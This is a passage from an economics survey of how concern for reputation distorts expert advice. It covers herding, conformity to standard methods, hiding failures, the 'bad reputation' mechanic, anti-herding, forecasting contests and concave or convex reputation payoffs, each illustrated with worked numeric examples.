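If a failure cost only 10 million, the company would launch even if it knew the tests conflicted. The second consultant's copying would not harm the company, because she recommends what it would have chosen with all the evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen call herding inefficient only when the client would have decided differently given the same information. Later clients may still lose out, since they never learn the result of the second test.

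A consultant concerned with reputation can occasionally reveal more information than a business owner concerned with profit. Suppose the prior is exactly 0.50, errors are independent, and a success earns more than a failure costs. An owner who gets a bad test result but sees a similar firm launch will launch too, so nobody learns about the bad result. A consultant in the same position expects the same reputation from either report and has no reason to hide the bad result. This advantage is fragile because it depends on the same special prior as Scharfstein and Stein's original claim.

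Bikhchandani and Sharma also point out that the investment costs the same for everyone in the model, however many people have already invested. In a stock market, early purchases would raise the price and make copying less attractive. They leave open how much this would reduce the harm.

Shared blame can also affect when people admit mistakes. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe a model by Rajan (1994) in which banks delay setting aside money for bad loans. In a bad year even able bankers' loans go wrong, so observers judge a banker who admits losses less harshly if others are admitting them too. As Devenow and Welch (1996) report in *Rational herding in financial economics*, Rajan found that New England banks did not raise their reserves for many quarters despite mounting losses. Once the first bank raised its reserves, almost all the others followed immediately.

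This pattern fits the model, but it doesn't show that reputation was the cause. The other banks also learned something about the state of the region's loans from the first bank's announcement. Devenow and Welch report evidence that such information spread between banks, and they list asset write-downs among the decisions that cascades might explain.

### Why managers stick to the usual method

An advisor can use the same method as her colleagues without copying their conclusions. This makes her results easier to compare with theirs, which protects her if everyone using the method has a bad year. In *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, Zwiebel (1995) used a model to show that most managers may therefore avoid an innovation that stochastically dominates the industry standard, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given level of profit and more likely to reach some levels.

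In Zwiebel's model, unlike Scharfstein and Stein's, managers know more about their own ability than the market does. Suppose a manager's annual profit is her own contribution plus luck. With the usual method, luck adds or subtracts 6 million with equal probability, and it is the same for everyone who uses that method. An employer can work out the luck from other managers' profits and subtract it. He dismisses anyone whose estimated contribution is below zero.

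A new method earns 1 million more on average, but luck also raises or lowers its earnings by 6 million. The employer can subtract the extra million when judging the manager, but can't tell how lucky the manager was, because this luck affects only the new method and nobody else is using it yet.

- A manager who contributes 2 million is safe with the usual method. With the new one, the employer will estimate her contribution at either plus 8 million or minus 4 million, so she has a 50% chance of losing her job. She sticks to the usual method.
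- If she contributes 8 million, even bad luck leaves her estimate at plus 2 million. She can safely use the new method, and will do so if she gets any share of the extra profit.
- A manager who loses the company 2 million is certain to be dismissed if she uses the usual method. The new method gives her a 50% chance of looking like someone who contributes 4 million, so she takes it.

Managers who contribute between zero and 6 million therefore all conform, while better and worse managers innovate. Zwiebel likewise found that managers of average ability are the least likely to innovate. The example leaves out what the employer could learn from a manager's choice of method. An employer who knows that only very good and very bad managers innovate may judge a failed innovation more harshly and a successful one more generously.

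The managers in the middle are cautious because their rewards drop suddenly if they are dismissed. If pay rose steadily with estimated ability, the manager who contributes 2 million would earn the same on average under either method, because the employer's overestimates and underestimates of her ability would cancel out. She would then choose the new method for its extra profit. Devenow and Welch cite evidence from Morck and colleagues (1989) that firms tend to dismiss top managers after performing worse than their industry, rather than after the whole industry does badly. This supports the assumption that employers compare managers with their peers, though it doesn't show that the comparison discourages innovation.

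The usual method also becomes safer as more people use it. Devenow and Welch explain that the benchmark gets more accurate as more managers adopt the same technology, which gives later managers a stronger reason to adopt it. A better method might be just as safe if everybody switched, but whoever switches first has no benchmark to protect them.

Copying can have causes other than concern for reputation. Bikhchandani and Sharma discuss a model by Maug and Naik (1996) in which a fund manager is paid more when her fund does well and less when a benchmark does well. She sees the benchmark investor's choices before making her own, and she moves toward them because they contain information about the stocks and because staying close to them protects her pay. She would do the same even if everyone already knew how able she was.

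An employer may find such a contract worthwhile because it encourages effort and deters incompetent applicants. In Maug and Naik's model, which has a single risky asset, the best available contract leads to some imitation. Admati and Pfleiderer (1997) found that when managers choose among several risky assets, the usual benchmark contracts are inefficient and don't solve these problems. The case for accepting imitation as a side effect of good incentives is therefore weaker for a typical fund, which holds several risky assets.

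### What makes each excuse work

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, independent advisors copy an earlier report because it makes one outcome more likely, and predicting that outcome gives them the best chance of being right. If the evaluator takes a wrong report at face value, the advisor loses the same amount of reputation whether or not the first advisor was wrong too. An error does less damage only when other advisors share it, and the evaluator must also know what they said and believe that able advisors tend to be wrong together.

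The benchmark in Zwiebel's model requires luck that affects everyone using the same method and an evaluator who can see their results, but the managers' judgements don't have to be correlated. The usual method loses this advantage if the evaluator can measure the luck in some other way. For example, a large trial of the new method could show how bad its results can be through bad luck alone.

Advisors can also defend a failure by saying they followed the accepted standard, such as a clinical guideline or an auditing rule. The evaluator only has to know the standard and be able to check that the advisor followed it. Advisors' errors don't have to be correlated, and the evaluator doesn't need to see other advisors' results. He may excuse the failure because he thinks advisors can't be expected to do more than follow the rules.

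An evaluator who cares only about ability will accept the defence that the advice was standard if able and less able advisors would all have given it, because he then can't learn anything about the advisor's ability from the outcome. This is the pooling equilibrium again, with the standard in place of the prior or the first advisor's report. The defence is weaker if applying the standard takes skill. For example, a doctor may have to judge whether a guideline suits an unusual patient, and a bad result could mean that she judged badly.

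A patient who sees one doctor once usually has no second opinion and doesn't know how similar patients fared elsewhere, but he can look up the guideline. A doctor who expects him to do so is safest recommending what the guideline says, even if no other doctor ever comments on the case.

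## Recommending the option whose failure will not be seen

A doctor who follows the guideline has a defence if the patient does badly, but one who advises against a risky operation may never need a defence, because nobody will see how the operation would have turned out.

Lukyanov and Vlasova work out how cautious this makes an advisor if, as they assume, safe advice leaves her reputation where it was.

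### How confident the advisor has to be

Let *p* be the probability, given everything the advisor knows, that the risky option will succeed. A visible success changes her reputation by *S*, and a visible failure changes it by *F*, which is negative. The client may also pay her a bonus *b* for a success, measured in the same units. If the client acts on risky advice, her expected gain is

*p*(*S* + *b*) + (1 − *p*)*F*.

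Safe advice gains her nothing, so she recommends the risk only when this sum is at least zero. The lowest confidence at which she will do so is

*p* = −*F* / (*S* + *b* − *F*).

Suppose a success adds 0.05 to her reputation, a failure subtracts 0.15, and there is no bonus. Because the loss is three times the gain, she needs a success to be three times as likely as a failure, so her cutoff is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. A bonus of 0.10 lowers it to 0.15/0.30, or 50%.

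Suppose the client is a company whose projects either earn 10 million or lose 10 million. It gains on average from any project with a better than even chance of success, but without the bonus its advisor doesn't mention those with a chance between 50% and 75%. A project with a 70% chance would earn the company 4 million on average but lower the advisor's expected reputation by 0.01. The company is unlikely to notice the problem, because it tries only projects with at least a 75% chance of success and its record looks excellent.

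How often the company acts on her risky recommendations doesn't affect the cutoff. If it acts on only half of them, her expected gain and expected loss are both halved, so she breaks even at the same confidence. She gives the same advice, but the company takes fewer risks and learns about her more slowly.

If she cares only about her reputation, caring more about it doesn't make her more cautious either. Doubling the value she puts on it doubles both *S* and *F*, so the cutoff stays at 75%. With the bonus of 0.10, the same doubling raises the cutoff from 50% to 60%, because the bonus is now smaller relative to *S* and *F*.

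### Whether caution grows with reputation

Lukyanov and Vlasova's main result is that advisors with better reputations can be more cautious. This requires the loss from a failure to grow, relative to the gain from a success, as reputation rises. Senior advisors would then propose risky options less often than junior ones, and succeed more often when they did.

Bayes' rule can produce that pattern. Suppose the evaluator believes that 90% of able advisors' risky recommendations succeed, against 70% of other advisors'.

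| Reputation beforehand | After a success | After a failure | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 88% |

The better-regarded advisor has less to lose from a failure, but she has much less to gain from a success, because the evaluator already expected her to succeed. A failure lowers an advisor's reputation by four times as much as a success raises it when her reputation is 0.50, and by more than seven times as much when it is 0.90.

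Lukyanov and Vlasova also suggest that well-regarded advisors are cautious because clients follow them more often, which exposes more of their failures. But the chance of being followed cancels out of the cutoff, so it can't explain the caution in this model. Their attempt to derive the condition from normally distributed signals also contains a slip in the algebra. It implies that advisors with higher reputations before a failure have lower ones afterward, but under Bayes' rule they would still have higher reputations after the same result.

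The condition can still hold, as the table shows, but it is an extra assumption. Lukyanov and Vlasova give a counterexample in which the reward for success grows so quickly with reputation that the best-regarded advisors take the most risk. This might happen in a profession where only the most famous advisors get the largest assignments.

### What safe advice does to a reputation

The 75% cutoff depends on safe advice leaving the advisor's reputation unchanged. That assumption is inconsistent with the rest of the example if the evaluator uses Bayes' rule. His opinion of an advisor may rise or fall after he sees her advice and any result, but on average it must stay the same, because if he expected it to rise, he should have raised it already.

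Suppose the projects she recommends are spread evenly between a 75% and a 100% chance of success. They then succeed 87.5% of the time, and each recommendation changes her reputation on average by

0.875 × 0.05 − 0.125 × 0.15 = +0.025.

Only an advisor exactly at the cutoff expects no change in reputation, and everyone above it expects to gain. If safe advice didn't lower anyone's reputation, reputations would rise on average, which would violate Bayes' rule.

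So far, each gain in reputation has been worth the same to the advisor. The contradiction remains if her payoff is concave, meaning that each further gain is worth less to her than the last. She then takes a risk only if she expects it to raise her reputation. The contradiction can disappear if her payoff is convex, meaning that each further gain is worth more. She may then accept a gamble that lowers her reputation on average, because she values the chance of a very high reputation so much.

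The evaluator could try to fix the problem by changing how much he reads into successes and failures. If he expects 87.5% of her recommendations to succeed, a success should raise his opinion of her less and a failure should lower it more. At that rate, a gain of 0.025 for a success and a loss of 0.175 for a failure would balance. But with those values she needs to be 87.5% confident before she recommends a risk, so her average success rate rises again and he has to make another correction. The corrections end only when she never recommends a risk, which is also how Holmstrom's investment example ended.

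If an advisor with a linear or concave payoff cares only about reputation and still recommends some risks, safe advice must also hurt her reputation, and that loss makes her less cautious. If safe advice lowers her reputation by *C*, her cutoff without a bonus becomes (−*F* − *C*)/(*S* − *F*). With the original gain of 0.05 and loss of 0.15, the cutoff falls from 75% to 65% when *C* is 0.02, and to the client's preferred 50% when *C* is 0.05.

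A 0.02 loss of reputation from a safe recommendation is consistent with Bayes' rule if, for example, the advisor recommends the risky option two thirds of the time and 80% of those projects succeed. Each risky recommendation then adds 0.01 to her reputation on average, and she makes two of them for every safe one, so the gains offset the loss.

#### A stake in the result

An advisor with a stake in the project can be cautious without any of these contradictions. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) assumes that success and failure are equally likely beforehand and that able advisors have more informative signals. As in Holmstrom's example, able and less able advisors give safe advice equally often, so the evaluator is right not to revise the advisor's reputation after safe advice.

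Suppose that in the model the advisor's confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 25% and 75%, and she recommends every project above 50%. Her recommendations succeed 62.5% of the time. With a suitable gap in ability, a success raises her reputation from 0.50 to 0.56 and a failure cuts it to 0.40, so her risky recommendations leave it at 0.50 on average. But if she recommends a project when she is only 50% confident, her expected reputation falls to 0.48, because the evaluator assumes her evidence is as strong as that of a typical advisor who recommends a risk, when it is weaker.

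An advisor with no stake in the project would keep raising her cutoff until she never recommended a risky project. Suppose, as before, that she would earn an extra 1 million in future fees if everyone knew her to be able. Her cutoff settles at about 55% if she also holds 2% of a project that earns or loses 10 million, and at about 59% if she holds 1%. She is still too cautious for the client in both cases, but far less so than at 75%.

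Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that career concerns alone need not make advisors cautious. If safe advice is uninformative, successes and failures are equally visible, and the payoff from reputation is linear, then taking a risk leaves the advisor's expected payoff unchanged, whatever her reputation. That result averages over all the evidence she might have, so it doesn't apply when she already knows that her evidence is only just good enough to justify the risk, which is when reputation distorts her advice.

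#### Evaluators who keep no record

The original assumption fits an evaluator who reviews only the projects that went ahead. A hospital might list each surgeon's operations and their results but not the operations she advised against.

This evaluator will overrate advisors who recommend risks, because he counts their gains and never marks anyone down for safe advice. Even so, an advisor with a 70% project does better not to recommend it. The 75% cutoff therefore holds only if the evaluator draws no conclusions from how often an advisor recommends caution. An automated learner that sees results only for the options it chose can also become too cautious, even without a reputation to protect.

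### When a warning stops people finding out

An evaluator who hasn't seen the result may still judge whether a warning was right. If most new products fail, he will probably assume that a warning about a particular one was correct. Camara and Dupuis build their model on this idea and give the example of a film critic who likes a film by a little-known director. If she recommends it, her readers will see it and may find it mediocre. If she pans it, few people will go, and she will seem to have been right.

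The consultants from the binary model, whose tests are right either 80% or 60% of the time, show how this works. They could report honestly at priors between 0.3 and 0.7, but only because the result always came out. Suppose the prior is 0.4, and a consultant gets a good test. She now thinks the product has a 61% chance. If the evaluator takes her report at face value, her expected reputation is:

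- 0.48 if she recommends the launch
- 0.43 if she warns against it and the result comes out anyway
- 0.52 if she warns against it and nobody ever learns the result

She therefore tells the truth if the result will come out whatever she says, and lies if a warning will keep it hidden. The warning raises her reputation above 0.50 because a bad test is a mild sign of ability. When most products fail, able consultants get bad tests 56% of the time and the others 52%.

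If the prior is 0.6, a bad test result is a mild sign of low ability, and an unchecked warning lowers a consultant's reputation to 0.48. She expects a reputation of 0.52 from recommending the launch after a good result but only 0.43 after a bad one, so she recommends it only after a good result and otherwise warns against it. Camara and Dupuis show that when a warning completely hides the launch's outcome and a recommendation fully reveals it, honest advice is possible only for priors from 0.5 up to the test's average reliability. For these consultants, the honest range shrinks from 0.3–0.7 to 0.5–0.7.

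Under a Bayesian evaluator, hiding the result makes advisors too negative only about options that already looked doubtful. Above 0.7, they again endorse the product whatever their tests show.

Clients can need advice most when an option is doubtful. If a success earns 10 million and a failure loses 10 million, a company won't launch a product with a 40% chance of success without further evidence. Honest reports would let it launch after a good test, and would be worth 1 million per product on average. Without them, it launches nothing. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry because it protects established firms from newcomers whose products people expect to be worse.

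#### When a better reputation makes advice worse

A critic's bad review can keep people from finding out whether she was right, but only if they trust it enough to stay away. Suppose people will see a film if they think it has at least a 25% chance of being good, and that 40% of films are good. If the critic is right 65% of the time, a bad review lowers the chance that the film is good to 26%. People still go and find out whether she was right, so she has no reason to lie. If she is right 70% of the time, a bad review lowers the chance to 22%. Nobody goes, so she can pan a film she liked without being found out, and readers who understand this can't trust her bad reviews.

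The better-regarded critic gives worse advice because her word is enough to stop anyone from checking it. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. It requires a prior below one half and an audience willing to try things that will probably disappoint. Lukyanov and Vlasova's result about senior advisors depends on failures hurting them relatively more, but the guru effect does not.

A second critic can weaken or strengthen the incentive to lie. Suppose one bad review would keep people away, but a good one and a bad one together would not. A critic who liked the film expects her rival to have liked it too, so panning it is less likely to hide the result and she has less to gain from lying. But if people would go despite one bad review and stay away after two, the second critic makes it possible to hide a result that would otherwise have become known. An independent rival makes no difference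 in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, where the result always becomes known.

The same logic applies to other ways of learning the result, such as customer reviews. Camara and Dupuis find that advisors can be honest over a wider range of priors when the audience gets more accurate feedback, so professional reviewers could become more honest if customers who try a product despite a warning then review it themselves.

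### Choosing what the market already favours

An advisor doesn't need to hide a bad result if she is rewarded before the result is known. Brandenburger and Polak (1996), in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, study managers who care about their company's current share price. They show that such a manager may do what investors think the company should do, even when his own information is better than theirs.

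Suppose a company has to choose between two projects, A and B, only one of which will work. The market thinks there is a 70% chance that it is A. The manager has private evidence that is right 80% of the time, and it points to B. Combining this evidence with the market's estimate, he puts the chance that B will work at 63%, so the shareholders would be better off with B.

If investors trusted him to follow his evidence, they would put the chance of success at 90% after he chose A and 63% after he chose B. Choosing A would raise the share price, so he chooses A. If investors realise that he would choose A whatever his evidence showed, they learn nothing from his choice and put A's chance of success at 70%. That is still higher than the 63% for B, so he has no reason to switch.

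The manager in this example cares about what the market thinks today, and A looks better today. He isn't trying to look able, and he doesn't expect A's failure to stay hidden. His incentive is closer to a reward for agreeing with the evaluator than to the fear of a visible failure in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model. His choice need not be cautious, since he would make a bold acquisition if the market favoured one.

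Brandenburger and Polak found that the market's prejudice can persist however many privately informed companies face a similar decision. They also found that managers who maximise the share price use information less efficiently than companies that herd while trying to maximise profits. The example suggests why. A first company interested only in profit would choose B when its evidence pointed to B, and later companies could learn from that. A first manager interested only in the share price would choose A, and so would everyone after him, so their choices would never reveal their evidence.

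### Avoiding what a bad advisor would do

The evaluators discussed so far were unsure of the advisor's ability. A client may also be unsure whether she is honest, and an honest advisor may then avoid advice that a dishonest one would give. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) built a model in which this avoidance makes the advice worthless.

The advisor is a car mechanic. Each customer comes at most once, with a car that is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer's payoff is 1 from the right repair, -2 from the wrong one, and 0 if he stays away. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Future customers see which repairs the mechanic has done but not whether the cars needed them.

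Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mechanic is bad. If good mechanics repair honestly, they replace half of all engines, while bad ones replace every engine, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Four replacements in a row raise the probability to 64%, and a fifth would raise it to 78%. Customers stay away once it passes two thirds, so the fifth replacement would end his career.

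Now a fifth car arrives, and it does need a new engine. If a good mechanic replaces the engine, no one will hire him again. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he harms this customer but proves that he isn't the bad type. In the version in Wolitzky's *Reputation in Markets* (2024), customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. With these payoffs, he then prefers the useless tune-up if he values each job at more than three quarters of the one before it.

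The fifth customer can work out that a good mechanic will give him a tune-up and a bad one will give him a new engine, whatever is wrong with the car. Either way the customer loses half a unit on average, so he stays away. A fourth replacement would therefore end the mechanic's career, which puts the fourth customer in a row whose car needs an engine in the same position. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody hires the mechanic at all, even though he is probably good and would like to help.

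Without the assumption that customers hire a mechanic known to be good, some customers may still come, but Ely and Välimäki showed that the good mechanic's average payoff falls toward zero as he becomes more patient. Patience normally makes reputation work better because a patient person will give up more today to protect it, but here the mechanic protects his reputation by doing the wrong repair.

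In this model a tune-up is the safe choice because a bad mechanic would never do one. Which advice looks innocent depends on what clients suspect. A surgeon suspected of operating for the money protects herself by advising against surgery, but if her patients suspected her of saving money for the hospital, she would protect herself by recommending surgery.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies which features of the story matter. The result requires that clients be free to stay away, and that anything the advisor could do to attract them could also look like the work of a bad advisor. Letting customers see how earlier repairs turned out doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. If customers could see exactly what had been wrong with each car, an honest engine replacement would never look suspicious, and the result would no longer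 hold.

Customers will also come if enough mechanics always do the right repair regardless of their reputation. A few may not be enough, because Wolitzky points out that when both these honest mechanics and the bad ones are rare, the honest ones must vastly outnumber the bad. The mechanic could instead give customers money, which the bad mechanic never does. But this works only if the gift is large enough to attract customers who expect only a tune-up, whatever the fault.

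The complete collapse also depends on each customer coming only once, because a one-time customer has no reason to accept a likely loss so that he or anyone else can learn whether the mechanic is honest. Ely and Välimäki showed that the collapse can be avoided when all the parties have long-run objectives, as a taxi company might if it sent its whole fleet to the same garage for years.

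## When concern for reputation makes advisors bolder

The honest mechanic does a useless tune-up to distinguish himself from dishonest mechanics, who would never do one. Similarly, an advisor can show her ability by giving advice that less able advisors would hesitate to give. This advice is often bold because well-informed advisors have more reason to depart from what everyone expects.

### Advisors who know how good they are

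In most of the models so far, the consultant knows no more about her ability than the evaluator does. Now suppose she knows it exactly. As before, half of all consultants have tests that are right 80% of the time, half have tests that are right 60% of the time, and four in five products sell. When consultants didn't know which group they were in, the prior chance of success was too high for honest advice, and they all predicted success.

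After a bad test, an able consultant now thinks success and failure are equally likely, while a less able one still puts the chance of success at 73%. If this difference led the evaluator to expect only able consultants to warn, the evaluator would take any warning as proof of ability, whatever happened to the product, and less able consultants would want to warn too.

In the most informative equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen found, able consultants always report a bad test and less able ones report it some of the time. With these numbers, the less able do so 76% of the time, and reputations change from 0.50 as follows:

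| Advice | Reputation if right | Reputation if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "It will fail" | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| "It will sell" | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Less able consultants sometimes hide a bad test result and endorse the product, so they make up a larger share of those who wrongly endorse than of those who wrongly warn. A wrong warning therefore damages a consultant's reputation less than a wrong endorsement. As a result, the less able consultant usually predicts failure after a bad test, even though she thinks the product has only a 27% chance of failing.

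The client is still better off with this boldness than when every consultant predicted success. If a success gains the company 10 million and a failure loses it 20 million, the company now earns about 4.5 million per product on average, up from 4 million. It would earn 4.8 million if only able consultants warned of failure, because a bad test result from a less able consultant is too weak as evidence to justify cancelling a launch.

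*Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) also found that whether managers herd depends on their private knowledge of their own ability. Managers with no such knowledge herd, and those with enough of it anti-herd, meaning they exaggerate their difference from the prevailing view.

When the forecast is a number, whether concern for reputation makes forecasters bolder or more cautious also depends on what the evaluator thinks they are reporting. Suppose everyone expects sales of 100,000 units, with a standard deviation of 40,000. An able forecaster's survey is reliable enough that she should give it a weight of three quarters in her estimate, while a less able forecaster should give hers only one quarter. If both report their honest estimates, the able forecaster's will be at least 40,000 units from the expected 100,000 about 25% of the time, and the less able forecaster's about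 5% of the time. An extreme forecast is therefore a sign of ability even before anyone knows the sales figure. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that forecasters are tempted to exaggerate even though the evaluator will later check the forecast against the outcome.

If the evaluator instead expects the raw survey result, the forecaster is again tempted to shade it toward the prior. Poor surveys produce more scattered results, so an extreme result suggests a less able forecaster. Asking "What do you expect?" can therefore push a forecaster away from the prior, while asking "What did your survey show?" can push the same person toward it.

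These are temptations to mislead a trusting evaluator. A fully rational evaluator can't be misled on average, so the forecasts again become vaguer. Able forecasters may then look like the timid ones. For example, if everyone reports only whether sales will be above or below the prior, an able forecaster with a very high estimate gives the same forecast as many less able people whose estimates are closer to 100,000.

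### Bold at first, stubborn later

An advisor who revisits a question also has her earlier view to defend. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied a manager who invests in one project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. She exaggerates her information at first but eventually becomes too reluctant to change her investments when new information arrives.

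The two forecasters show why the same motive can do both. Suppose each of them runs a second survey that is as reliable as her first, and revises her estimate honestly. The standard deviations of their changes are:

| Forecaster | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 35,000 | 13,000 |
| Less able | 20,000 | 15,000 |

The able forecaster moves further at first because her survey is more informative, and then moves less because she has less to learn from the second survey. A big first move therefore suggests good information, while a big second move suggests that the first survey was uninformative. A manager who wants to look able will invest too heavily on her first evidence and then stick with the decision for too long. If the surveys were much less informative, it would take more rounds before the able forecaster began to move less than others.

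In Prendergast and Stole's model, the market judges the manager by her investments without seeing how the project turns out. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the equilibrium reveals all her information, so the market isn't fooled. She is in the same position as Holmstrom's hard-working manager. The market allows for her exaggeration, and if she stopped, she would look less able than she is.

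Avery and Chevalier's model is compatible with Prendergast and Stole's, although the two seem to predict opposite changes over a career. If managers gradually learn how able they are, Avery and Chevalier's model implies that they herd early in their careers and later anti-herd, departing from what other people expect. Prendergast and Stole's manager starts bold and becomes conservative, in that she refuses to depart from what she herself did before. An experienced advisor could do both, contradicting her colleagues every year while never revising her own opinion.

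### Contradicting other people's advice

Suppose an adviser's recommendation has raised a manager's estimate of a product's chance of success to 80%, the same as in the consultants' example. The manager then runs her own test and decides whether to launch. If she knows her ability, and the evaluator will learn whether the product would have sold, her incentives are the same as the consultant's. A less able manager whose test result is bad would overrule the adviser about three times in four, although her test is too weak to justify it.

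In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, Levy (2004) found that decision makers with career concerns contradict the prior and other people's recommendations too often. They do so because going against good advice suggests that they had information of their own, while following it shows only that they listened. Some of Levy's decision makers don't consult anyone, even when advice is free.

The advisers respond by distorting their advice. Even an adviser who cares only about the outcome will bias her recommendation if she expects the manager to overrule it too readily, so the manager's concern for reputation can by itself make advice less truthful. As the working paper *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000) notes, none of this requires managers and advisers to compete for wages or a future job.

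Competition gives advisors another reason to disagree. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is most valuable when she is the only able one. If this advantage is large enough, the second expert always opposes the first. Otherwise, she may herd.

The two consultants from the earlier example, whose errors coincide when both are able, show how large the premium has to be. The first consultant predicts success, the second gets a bad test, and the evaluator takes both reports at face value. On average, he will then believe:

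| Second consultant's report | Chance that only she is able | Chance that both are able |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | 33% | 0% |
| Copies the first | 19% | 37% |

Two able consultants never disagree, so if the second warns of failure after the first has predicted success, they cannot both be able. If the second consultant has a bad test but values being the only able consultant less than about 2.5 times as much as being one of two, she copies the first. Between about 2.5 and 10.7 times, she reports the bad test honestly. From about 10.7 times, she would predict failure even if her test had come out good, so the client would learn nothing from her report.

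Ottaviani and Sørensen's finding that competition over reputation changes nothing does not apply here, because it depends on the advisors' errors being independent. If the errors were independent here, contradicting the first consultant would not change the evaluator's opinion of him once the outcome is known.

### Prizes for the closest forecast

A contest rewards forecasters for being right when few others are. Suppose ten forecasters predict whether a product will sell, and those who are right split a prize of 100,000 equally. None of them has private evidence, and all think the product has a 70% chance of selling.

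If nine forecasters predict success, the tenth can expect 0.7 × 10,000 = 7,000 from joining them, but 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,000 from predicting failure. She predicts failure, and others have reason to follow until seven predict success and three predict failure. Each forecaster can then expect 10,000 and nobody gains by switching, so three of the ten predict an outcome they think is unlikely. Marinovic and colleagues describe a similar result for a very large contest without private information, in which the distribution of forecasts matches the prior.

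When forecasters do have private evidence, they exaggerate it. The earlier forecaster's survey pointed to 140,000 when everyone expected 100,000, and the survey and the prior were equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 120,000, but in a large winner-take-all contest she says about 125,000. Going slightly above her best estimate barely reduces her chance of winning, because that chance peaks at her best estimate. But it noticeably reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize, because their forecasts cluster around 100,000.

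When advisors shade their forecasts to protect their reputations and the evaluator sees through it, they end up giving vague forecasts. In a contest, advisors keep exaggerating even if others see through it, because the prize depends on the forecast itself and not on what anyone infers from it.

Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives. Let θ be the weight on reputation divided by the weight on the prize, with sales measured in standard deviations of the prior. The same forecaster then says:

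- about 125,000 when θ is 0
- 120,000, her honest estimate, when θ is 0.25
- about 115,000 when θ is 0.5

Once θ reaches 1, she can give only a vague forecast. She forecasts honestly only when the two motives balance exactly, so an employer who adds a prize to counter timid forecasting could easily make her forecasts too bold.

### How much each gain in reputation is worth

Informative advice leaves an advisor's reputation unchanged on average but makes it more variable. An advisor with a concave payoff, who values each further gain in reputation less, would rather avoid that risk, while one with a convex payoff wants to take it.

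Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, applies this to experts who leave out the conditions that would make their advice more accurate. For example, a doctor might say "have the treatment" instead of "have the treatment if you develop this symptom". Suppose the treatment is right for half of all patients. Following a competent doctor's conditional advice leads to the right decision 90% of the time, compared with 50% for an incompetent doctor's. One doctor in four is competent, and the doctors don't know which ones are.

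The simple advice is right half the time whoever gives it, so it leaves the doctor's reputation at 0.25. The conditional advice is right 60% of the time. It raises her reputation to 0.375 when it is right and lowers it to 0.0625 when it is wrong, so her reputation still averages 0.25.

A doctor whose payoff is linear in her reputation gives the conditional advice, because it helps the patient and does her reputation no harm on average. A convex payoff gives her another reason to give it. With a concave payoff, she has to weigh the patient's benefit against the risk to her reputation. Davies considers a doctor who values a correct decision at 1 and whose payoff from reputation is *w* times its square root. The doctor switches to the simple advice once *w* exceeds 3.07. Davies thinks values that high are plausible when *w* represents the value of future work. For an expert who will advise ten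 more times and discounts each later period by 5%, the future decisions could be worth 7.6 times as much as today's.

Many advisors either keep their job or lose it, so their payoff jumps at a cutoff. Suppose the client rehires a doctor only if her reputation is at least 0.50, and the job is worth at least as much to her as a correct decision. A doctor at 0.60 gives the simple advice, because conditional advice would bring a 26% chance of being wrong and losing the job. A doctor at 0.40 gives the conditional advice, because she would lose the job with simple advice but has a 66% chance of being right and rising to 0.55 with conditional advice. In this example conditional advice is also better for the patient, so the doctor with the worse reputation gives the better advice.

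Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, reach a similar conclusion about an expert who can approve a client's project or hold it back, and whose wage from routine work rises with her reputation. If her payoff from reputation is linear or convex, she never holds back a project that the client would carry out. If it is concave, she may hold back such a project, and making the project easier to carry out can make this problem worse.

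This is because a failure is stronger evidence against the expert when the client has worked hard. Suppose able experts' favourable assessments are right 90% of the time and others' 60%, and that a sound project succeeds with a probability equal to the client's effort. A failure then lowers the expert's reputation from 0.50 to 0.44 if effort is 0.5, and to 0.35 if effort becomes easier and the client raises it to 0.8. A success raises it to 0.60 in both cases. With higher effort, less of a failure can be blamed on the client, so the expert may refuse to approve a project even though it has become more likely to succeed.

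In the earlier example, the advisor on risky projects was cautious even though her payoff was linear. She knew when her evidence was weaker than the evaluator would assume, and in those cases she expected a recommendation to lower her reputation. Davies's doctor has no such private knowledge, so only the shape of her payoff can make her cautious or bold.

#### Gambling without any evidence

A sufficiently convex reward can lead people to predict when they know nothing. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models analysts who know whether they are experts or quacks and choose when, if ever, to make a prediction. Experts may discover the answer, and they announce it as soon as they do. Quacks never learn anything and can only guess.

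Suppose half of all analysts are experts, there are two periods, and an expert who doesn't yet know the answer has a 50% chance of finding it in each. The two possible answers are equally likely. Let the payoff in each period be the square of the odds that the analyst is an expert, which makes a very high reputation disproportionately valuable. Quacks then guess in the first period about 52% of the time. Reputations start at 0.50 and move as follows:

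- An early prediction lowers the analyst's reputation to 0.49 until the answer comes out, while staying silent raises it to 0.51.
- A correct early prediction then raises it to 0.66, and a correct late one to 0.64.
- A wrong prediction cuts it to zero, because experts never guess.
- An analyst who never makes a prediction ends at 0.56.

A quack who guesses early can expect a final reputation of 0.33, compared with 0.56 if she says nothing. She guesses because the reward for a very high reputation makes up for the difference. Smirnov and Starkov suggest that this fits markets in which a few stars earn most of the rewards. If the top reputations aren't worth the gamble, analysts generally make their predictions all on one date instead of over several.

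### Classifying a new case

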